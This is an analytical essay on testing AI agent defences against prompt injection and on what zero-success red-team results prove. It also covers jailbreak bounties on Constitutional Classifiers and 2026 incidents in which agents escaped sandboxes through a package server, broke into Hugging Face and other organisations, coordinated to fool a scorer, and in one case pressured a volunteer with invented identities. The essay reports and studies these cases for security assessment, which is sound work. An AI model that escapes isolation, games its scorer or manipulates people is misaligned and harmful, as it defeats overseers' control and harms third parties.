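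### Adaptive attacks on gates

All the attacks described so far were fixed in advance or written without regard to the gate. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published a test of an attack designed against Progent. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and the same model wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. In the table, the standard attack is AgentDojo's own.

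| Suite | Attack success: no gate, standard attack | Attack success: Progent, standard attack | Attack success: Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no gate | Tasks completed: Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

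An attack designed to beat a defence should do at least as well as one that was not, so the fall in success rate from 4.2% to 2.6% is suspicious. The attack described the malicious action as routine and pre-approved to fool the model writing the rules, but the agent read the same description. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which lowered the success rate more than the deception raised it.

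The researchers did not run the adaptive attack against an agent with no gate, so the 2.6% success rate does not show how much Progent helped. That rate would be strong evidence for Progent if the attack succeeded half the time without the gate, but weak evidence if it succeeded only 5% of the time, because there would have been very few successful attacks to prevent.

The same problem is clearer in the Workspace suite. The malicious text reached the agent, but the tasks mostly asked it to read and summarise, and the small model ignored the text and answered the question. The suite's zeros therefore don't measure how well Progent stops attacks. Including the suite also lowers the three means, which are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0% without it. The suite does show a drop in usefulness, since the agent completed about half as many tasks with Progent's gate as without it.

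Shi and colleagues had already tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's rules, using GPT-4o and a simulated user who approved every change. Attack success rates stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The test was tougher in one respect, because there was no careful approver to reject bad changes. But Shi and colleagues were testing a defence they had designed, and others might try harder to break it.

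*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tests CoDA, a defence for diffusion language models, against a more persistent attacker. These models draft a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. At each step, CoDA removes tool names, recipients and other values that the policy for the user's task forbids. The attacker used a search algorithm from the study that broke twelve earlier defences, with 100 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario. After each failed injection, a language model explained why it had failed.

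No attack succeeded against CoDA in any of the four suites, on either of two models, when it used policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds. The same search became steadily more successful against undefended agents, so the attacker was capable. The test of Progent had not established this about its own attacker. With CoDA, the agent completed about as many tasks as without it in two suites, more in Travel and moderately fewer in Banking.

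When language models wrote the policies from the user's request and no person checked them, the attacker succeeded in around 10% of the Banking scenarios. The enforcement had not changed, so the policies were probably at fault. This is a reason to have staff write and review the rules for the office assistant's gate.

The absence of successful attacks is less surprising than the 100 attempts suggest. The policy is fixed before the agent reads the injection, and each attacker's goal in AgentDojo requires particular tool calls. If the policy forbids those calls and CoDA enforces it correctly, no wording can succeed, however many the attacker tries. The search tested whether an unusual injection could expose bugs in the enforcement, but not whether an attacker could do harm with the calls that the policy allows. The attacker also had no access to the policy, although Cardei and colleagues argue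 that knowing it would not help an attacker break it.

### A harder target or weaker attackers

Adaptive attacks broke most of the earlier defences that relied on a model's judgement, but they have barely changed the results for gates. One explanation is that fixed rules are harder to attack. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until a classifier makes a mistake, but rewording does not affect a fixed rule, so the attacker needs a harmful action that the rule permits or a flaw in the gate.

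The other explanation is that gates have not yet faced attackers as strong. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack on one small model, and did not try attacks that use the model's internal values. Even some newer tests do not tailor their attacks to gates. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) includes both Progent and CaMeL, but it rewrites its attacks to evade a detector, for up to three rounds.

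I think the first explanation is right about wording but otherwise unproven. CoDA's results are good evidence that rewording an injection does not defeat a correct rule. But attackers broke the earlier defences by targeting whatever each one relied on, and gates rely on accurate rules, correct labels and harmless permissions. People who have targeted these have found weaknesses quickly. For example, Garby and colleagues found CaMeL's labelling errors by studying how its interpreter worked.

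Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the clearest warning that a system can do well on a benchmark and still be vulnerable. On their benchmark of systems with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, with no additional policies. But the same arrangement failed against the researchers' own attack, the instruction hidden in a database of job applicants. The benchmark's attacks had seldom exploited the gap between agents, which a person who understood the design could do on purpose.

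*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a better way to test the gate itself. Its researchers insert the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. This prevents a cautious model from making a weak gate look strong. However, the inserted call comes from the benchmark, so the method shows only whether the gate blocks that call, not whether it blocks other calls that might do the same harm.

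In a test that could separate the two explanations, skilled attackers would have the rules, the source code and control of the model, and could choose any sequence of calls. The test would measure the harm done, not the agent's intentions, using tasks that the agent can complete with the gate on. Attackers testing the office assistant would probably look for ways to do harm through actions the gate allows, such as sending calendar invitations to outside guests, and spend little time on the wording of emails.

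## Calculating what zero successful attacks shows

When the team attacking the office assistant reports no successes, the company still doesn't know how often similar attacks would succeed or whether a working exploit exists. The failed attempts are fairly direct evidence about the success rate. Whether an exploit exists is harder to judge, but it matters more for the company's claim because an attacker who finds one reliable exploit can reuse it.

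Engineers who assess safety-critical software separate the same two unknowns. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability that a program fails when something calls on it as a product:

P(failure) = P(failure if there is a fault) × P(there is a fault)

The product can be low because the program probably has no fault, or because a fault would rarely cause a failure. Either is sufficient if failures are accidental. But an attacker looks for the input that triggers the fault and sends it deliberately, which pushes the probability of failure, given a fault, towards 1.

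A public contest shows how different the two answers can be. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to plant instructions in content that 13 models were reading. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. A random sample of 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have had about a 61% chance of containing only failures. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had broken Claude and GPT models worked on the same models again at least half the time.

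### An upper bound on the success rate

Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, whatever happened in the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 attempts, the number of prompts in a well-known benchmark called AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

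There is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. They limited it to series of more than 30 patients, because the shortcut overstates the bound when *n* is small:

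| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 5% |

The last column shows how easily a test can have zero successful attacks by luck. If one attack in a thousand works, about 59% of tests with 520 attacks will still have no successes.

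A success rate of one in a thousand is also less reassuring when attackers can send emails for free. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. By the same arithmetic, if the true rate were at the upper bound of 0.57%, another 520 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A clean run of 520 therefore does not rule out, at the usual confidence level, a success rate high enough that a second run of the same length would very probably break the system.

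The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no successful attacks. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, though people often read it that way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the same distinction about certificates based on event rates. These certificates limit how often a tester wrongly certifies a system with a high rate, but they don't give a probability that the system is safe or show that no method of attack exists.

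In Singh's own experiments, 20 runs of a banking agent without an attack produced no security violations. Singh used an upper limit of 16.8% for the normal violation rate instead of assuming it was zero. The formula above gives 13.9% for 20 runs. Singh's figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025.

The upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the bound to be cautious may get bad results when they feed it into a later calculation or decision. Trying to assume nothing doesn't solve the problem, because different ways of doing so give different estimates. After 520 attempts with no successes, an analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.19%. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives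 about 0.10%. The paper advises including what one knows about the system in the calculation.

### What counts as one attempt

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent, but prompt injection attempts rarely are. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one person succeeded with 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel. Failed attacks cluster too, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next.

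Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied software that shuts down a nuclear power plant in an emergency. They found that assuming the tests are independent can lead to extremely optimistic conclusions from a failure-free record, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

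The usual correction is the design effect. If the attempts come in families of *m* variants, and ρ measures how closely outcomes within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same), then

effective number of attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 520 attempts are 52 tricks with ten wordings each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 attempts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 52, and the bound is 5.6%. With 25 wordings of each trick and ρ still at 0.1, Kaur calculates that the effective number of attempts falls to 29% of the actual number.

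Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide because statisticians derived it for the spread of an average, not for runs of zeros. A beta-binomial model, which allows each family its own success rate, gives the probability of seeing no successes directly. For 52 families of ten and ρ = 0.1, it gives a bound of about 0.8%.

Either way, the testers need a value for ρ, and they can't estimate it from a run in which every attack fails. Without any successes, they can't tell whether attacks in the same family tend to succeed together. The company could estimate ρ by sending the same emails to the copy of the assistant with its defences off, where some of them should work, though the defended system may behave differently.

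It also has to decide what to count. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is missing. Singh adds that the separate actions in one run are not extra trials, and that a run with no usable outcome should be left out of the denominator. If 100 of the company's 520 emails crashed the test program, the bound should be calculated from the other 420.

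Kaur argues that when an attacker adapts, a whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has carried out one trial, because neither the probes nor their chances of success are independent. A second trial requires a different operator, or a new random seed if the attacker is a program, with nothing carried over from the first.

Suppose five separate teams each send the office assistant 1,000 emails, revising as they go, and none succeeds. Treating these as 5,000 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the chance that another attempt would succeed, but treating them as five campaigns gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed. Five unsuccessful campaigns may still be impressive, but only for some reason other than their number, such as evidence that each team usually finds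 flaws.

### Attackers who choose other attacks

Even with independent attempts, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose none of the company's 520 emails include a request to invite an outside guest to a meeting, and such requests always work. The average success rate for the company's mixture of attacks is then zero, but an attacker who sends only these requests succeeds 100% of the time. Sending 50,000 more emails from the same mixture would tighten the bound but not lower that attacker's success rate.

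Kaur argues in general terms that a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs in use. The harmful inputs may lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that real users or attackers reach almost every time. For ordinary random failures, testers can often supply the link by sampling inputs from real use. Attackers deliberately break it by looking for whatever the test left out.

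In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have reported zero successes. But the sample also included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and these worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Measuring how closely a test resembles real attacks would help, but the data are lacking. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from ordinary chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. This is weak evidence about attackers, who don't write like ordinary users either. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

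The link can instead come from the design. If a script checks all 1,200 combinations of tool and recipient, there is no need for a representative sample, but the check doesn't cover routes that bypass the gate.

### The likelihood ratio

An upper bound says which success rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result. It doesn't say how far the result should change anyone's mind about whether the system is safe. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces a successful attack on an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it produces one on a system with acceptable risk. For *n* independent trials with no success,

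likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and the further it falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours safety. Kaur gives some invented values to show how it behaves:

| Procedure | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates safe from unsafe systems | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
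| Campaign that succeeds against almost any system | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

The single campaign in the middle row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts. A high attack success rate is not enough. In the last row, five campaigns by attackers who break nearly everything provide slightly less evidence than one campaign by attackers who break mainly unsafe systems.

A trial against a safe system can still count as a success if "safe" means a low but tolerable success rate, or if a faulty judge reports a success that never happened. But if the question is whether any exploit exists, and the testers have to reproduce an exploit before they report it, then q₀ is close to zero and the ratio reduces to (1 − q₁)ⁿ.

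The same approach shows when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, Kaur compares an unsafe rate with a safe rate half as high:

| Rates compared | Ratio after a clean result | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |

In the top row, both results favour the lower rate. In the bottom row, one failure favours the higher rate more strongly than a clean result favours the lower one. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where *r* is the safe rate divided by the unsafe one. For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, that rate is 0.13%.

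Kaur correctly concludes that above this rate a clean result outweighs a single failure. But the range in which it outweighs a failure that counts against the system is narrow, from 0.13% to about 0.27%. Above 0.27%, even a single failure counts in the system's favour. These comparisons concern rates, not whether an exploit exists.

The calculation's weak points are its inputs. Kaur's q₁ comes from a positive control, whose flaw may not resemble the flaws that matter. q₀ is even harder to measure, because someone has to know that a system is acceptably safe before measuring how often the procedure succeeds against it. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which understates the evidence from a clean result. The exponent *n* assumes that trials are independent. A model that recognises a test and then behaves in one fixed, cautious way would undermine that assumption, because each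 further trial would examine the same behaviour.

Kaur also argues that no affordable benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety for very rare harms. Suppose a benchmark can run at most 100,000 independent trials, evidence is useful if it at least halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and a safe system causes harm half as often as an unsafe one. The benchmark then can't provide useful evidence if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Adaptive attackers might be able to test for rarer harms because they search for the rare cases. Kaur thinks the most important open question about the result is how much rarer those harms could be.

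### The chance that a flaw remains

The office assistant's owner can now ask how likely it is that an exploitable flaw remains after a campaign with no successful attacks. Suppose the company put the chance of such a flaw at 30% before the exercise, and the team has a 60% chance of finding one if it exists, based on the check with planted flaws.

Imagine 1,000 assistants like this one, of which 300 have a flaw. The team finds it in 180 of them and misses it in 120. The 700 sound assistants all give clean results too, if the team never reports a false exploit. That makes 820 clean results, of which 120 come from flawed assistants, or 14.6%. As a formula,

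P(flaw after a clean result) = 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 14.6%

One clean campaign therefore halves the company's estimate. Three independent campaigns would all miss a flaw with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so three clean results would leave a 2.7% chance of a flaw.

These figures depend heavily on the detection probability, which the company estimated from only ten planted flaws. At 26%, the bottom of the 95% interval, one clean campaign leaves a 24% chance of a flaw, only slightly below the initial 30%, while at 88%, the top of the interval, it leaves 4.9%. Uncertainty about the team's ability also matters more as campaigns accumulate, because if the team is less able than estimated, every campaign is more likely to miss a flaw. If the company starts by treating every detection probability as equally likely and then updates on the six flaws found out of ten, three clean campaigns by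 equally able teams leave about a 4% chance of a flaw, rather than 2.7%.

Ecologists do the same calculation when they decide whether a pest has gone from an island. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, give the example of two islands where managers put out poison for rats, covering all of one island but leaving large gaps on the other. The managers then survey both islands equally thoroughly and find no rats. They should be more confident that the fully covered island is free of rats, because its rats were less likely to have survived the poison.

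The care taken in designing the assistant is the equivalent of bait coverage. If the company had started with a 70% chance of a flaw, perhaps because nobody had reviewed the gate's code, one clean campaign would lower it to 48%, while a starting figure of 5% would fall to 2%. Ramsey and colleagues list expert opinion, results from similar programmes and simulations as sources for the starting figure. The company could look at how often earlier exercises found exploits in comparable systems, and should repeat the calculation with several starting figures because no one can justify exactly 30%.

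The formula can also show how much testing the company needs. To lower the probability of a flaw from 30% to 5% with one clean campaign, the company would need a team with an 88% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. If each team has a 60% chance, two independent clean campaigns would lower the probability only to 6.4%, so the company would need three.

Ramsey and colleagues also warn against judging areas separately and then declaring the whole region clear. If managers are 95% sure that each of ten independent zones is clear, the chance that all ten are clear is 60%. By the same calculation, a company that is 95% sure about each of eight routes into its assistant can be only 66% sure about all eight.

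### The objection that absence of evidence proves nothing

A clean result is evidence of security whenever the test had some chance of finding a flaw, because the result is then more likely from a sound system than from a flawed one. Some readers will object that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and Anderson's verdict on failed tiger teams, that security was "unknown", sounds similar. That objection holds only if the team had no chance of detecting the flaw, in which case the company's 30% probability of a flaw stays at 30%. If detection was certain, the probability falls to zero. In between, the odds of a flaw after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the chance that the team would have missed the flaw.

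Vets use this reasoning to declare a region free of a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes its subject as turning the absence of evidence into measured evidence of absence. The vets choose a "design prevalence", the lowest share of animals they would expect to be infected if the disease were present. If that share is 1% and the test never misses an infected animal, 299 animals tested from a large infected population would all be negative less than 5% of the time.

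The comparison makes software tests look more conclusive than they are, because a flaw in the package proxy doesn't multiply. Infections spread and rats breed, so anything the first survey missed becomes easier to find later, and Ramsey and colleagues include that growth in their estimates. Testing the proxy is more like searching for one last rat, which is the case those ecologists usually plan for.

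The objection is right that the probability never reaches zero, because no real test finds everything. The calculation is therefore consistent with Herley's point that no observation can establish that a system is secure. "Unknown" is also a fair description of the result when nobody has measured how often the team finds flaws.

### Shared blind spots

The fall from 14.6% to 2.7% assumed that the three campaigns were independent, so that a flaw missed by the first team had the same chance as any other of being found by the second. Suppose instead that a third of possible flaws are invisible to every team, and that each team finds 90% of the rest. A team's overall detection probability is still 60%, so the first campaign gives the same answer as before. The later ones do not:

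| Clean campaigns | Chance of a flaw: independent, each finds 60% | Chance of a flaw: a third invisible, each finds 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 12.5% |

After two campaigns, nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws that no team can see, and further campaigns of the same kind barely reduce it.

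The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how such a blind spot can mislead searchers. They first listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) reports that the wreckage lay in an area this search had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had probably failed. More listening in the same place would not have helped, because every pass depended on a working beacon. Analysts later recalculated the most likely locations on the assumption that the beacons had failed, and the 2011 search started at the centre of the new map and quickly found the wreckage. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), one of the analysts explains that a proper calculation after the silent search would have allowed for two possibilities, that the beacons had failed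 or that they were working but the searchers had missed them.

Red teams can share blind spots. If every team can only send emails, for example, they might all leave the container untested. Teams that use the same AI model to look for bugs will tend to miss the same bugs, and teams that work from the company's list of routes will all miss a route that isn't on it.

An assessor cannot detect this problem from the results alone. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a program may pass a long run of tests because all the inputs were easy, or because the software generating them never produces the kind of input that causes a failure. More tests from the same source cannot rule out either explanation, so the assessor needs another kind of evidence. Records from live use have a similar gap. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a security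 control that detects 70% of attacks and misses the other 30%. The missed attacks never enter its logs, so a detection rate estimated from the logs alone rises towards 100% as the logs grow.

Planted flaws can provide the missing evidence. In the office assistant's check, the team found all six planted flaws in the gate and the container, and none of the four in the proxy, the isolation software and the side channel. This suggests that the team is nearly certain to find some kinds of flaw and has little chance of finding others, rather than having a 60% chance of finding any flaw. If so, and if real flaws are spread across the components in the same way, the chance of a flaw is 14.6% after one clean campaign and still 14.6% after ten by the same team.

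Ramsey and colleagues recommend combining methods for this reason. Cameras and tests for DNA in the environment can detect animals that avoid traps, because the animals don't have to touch anything. For the assistant, combining methods could mean hiring a specialist in network services and isolation software. Suppose that three ordinary campaigns have left a 12.5% chance of a remaining flaw, as in the table, and that the specialist would find 80% of the flaws the other teams cannot see. If the specialist also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.8%, whereas a fourth ordinary campaign would leave it at 12.5%.

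## Why flaws appear after clean tests

Suppose several teams attack the office assistant without success, and a year later somebody uses it to steal someone's email. The flaw may have already been there during the tests, somewhere no tester looked. Attackers may have become more capable since then, or the company may have changed the system.

One flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, involved all three causes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the mistake to 2003, when programmers added support for a popular video format. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. Reviewers and automated tools then missed it for 16 years, until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it.

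### Old flaws in well-tested software

FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* quotes Anthropic as saying that automated tools had run a faulty line of FFmpeg's code five million times without catching the problem.

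FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices, and the line of code fails only when a frame has 65,536 of them. Real videos have a handful per frame, and random changes to ordinary video files will hardly ever produce a frame with so many. The five million test runs therefore kept executing the line without triggering the flaw.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network, and it combined two mistakes that usually did no harm separately. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

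These discoveries show that decades of use and testing can miss a flaw, though such a flaw may not be dangerous. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that isolates virtual machines. Code inside a virtual machine could use it to corrupt the host's memory, but the model couldn't produce a working exploit. None of the three flaws would by itself refute a claim about stolen data, like the one for the office assistant.

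Another Anthropic experiment shows how much attackers can improve while the target stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a newer model, produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A company that had given Opus 4.6 twenty attempts would probably have seen no exploits and might have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

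Such improvements can make a claim about effort false even if nobody changes the system. The office assistant's owner claimed that an outsider would need at least 40 working days of expert effort, but that may stop being true as soon as a better model becomes available. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

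### A safeguard that survived its bounty

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen a chatbot's input and output for dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. Unlike a policy gate, they rely on a model's judgement, but few AI safeguards have such a long public record of attacks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined for this contest as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

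The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built an updated version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had a second clean result. Anthropic also changed the conditions by announcing cash prizes on the third day. The updated version was a different system from the prototype, so its failure doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show the danger of applying that result to a new version.

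In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks of the classifiers. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. That doesn't include the months researchers spent developing the attack, but once they had developed it, breaking the classifiers no longer required thousands of hours of human work.

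A later bounty had a similar outcome. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that participants found no universal jailbreak of one redesigned version. Experts outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's clean result was accurate for its participants, but the outside experts were better attackers.

### The package server at OpenAI

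The office assistant's package proxy closely resembles a real system at OpenAI, which trains and tests models in containers meant to have little or no direct internet access. In 2026 these containers got software from an internal package server running Artifactory. That July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out through this server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was to exploit practice targets, not the package server or another company. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

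The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident gives enough dates to ask what an observer could reasonably have concluded at each stage.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package server contact an outside address on its behalf, and the attempt failed. This was weak evidence that the server was secure, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate after a single failure is 95%, and the agent was trying to finish a spreadsheet rather than search for flaws.

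By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server using the same general kind of attack, relying partly on information they had left for one another in files on the server. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time, but agents were still sending such requests in June. Most likely, the server was already vulnerable on 8 May and the first agent had not found the right way in.

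In late June agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the server. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found the intrusion and took the server offline. Over 5 and 6 July they deployed a rebuilt server, removed a password that many containers shared, blocked the functions that contained the flaw and restricted the requests agents could make.

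The repair closed the route that the responders knew about, but it was much weaker evidence that the rest of the server was secure. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July added little confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI attributes this to a separate, previously unknown flaw. If engineers had repeated the June attack before resuming the tests, it would probably have failed even though the server was still unsafe.

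Fixing a flaw makes a system more secure, but finding it is also evidence that the component is prone to such flaws and may contain more. The package server, Artifactory, did contain more. By 13 July agents had also exploited flaws in how it handled container images and Ruby software packages. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these containers, so agents could no longer use any of its flaws, known or undiscovered, as a way out.

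The attackers had changed too. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent, and the message board and the route to the internet were available during part of its training. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. Some of this probing earned rewards, which would have reinforced it. The attacker that failed on 8 May was therefore less practised than the one at work in July.

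### What the agents did together

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

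OpenAI intended these agents to work in isolation. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. As a result, the group reached milestones that single agents could not have. A clean result from 1,200 separate agents would provide little evidence about such a group, because each agent would have had to start without information from the others.

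OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. METR's investigators differ slightly, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, few companies would have included their own spreadsheet agents among the attackers to test against.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity. The counts are therefore best read as estimates, though these limits hardly affect the conclusion that the agents in the transcripts worked together on a large scale.

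### Broken isolation and open access

Headlines about AI models "escaping" in 2026 covered several different failures, and each calls for a different test:

| Case | Was internet access intended? | How the models got it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | No | Broke out of a sandbox after a tester told it to try |
| OpenAI, May to July | Not by this route | Exploited flaws in the package server |
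| Anthropic, April to July | No | A configuration mistake had left it open |
| AISI, July | Yes | AISI had granted it |

The April case was a red-team success in the usual sense. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model developed an exploit to reach outside systems and then emailed the researcher in charge. The case shows what the model could do when asked, but not how often it would try unprompted.

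Anthropic's other cases involved no escape. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

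The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed it until the review in late July. Reviewers reading transcripts from 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have missed all six incidents about 96% of the time. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test machine would have exposed the mistake before the first run, and Anthropic says that checking the access paths in advance would have helped. An expert attack on the sandbox software could have correctly found no flaw in that software and still left the mistake in place.

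Even that check would have found nothing wrong in AISI's case, because the institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

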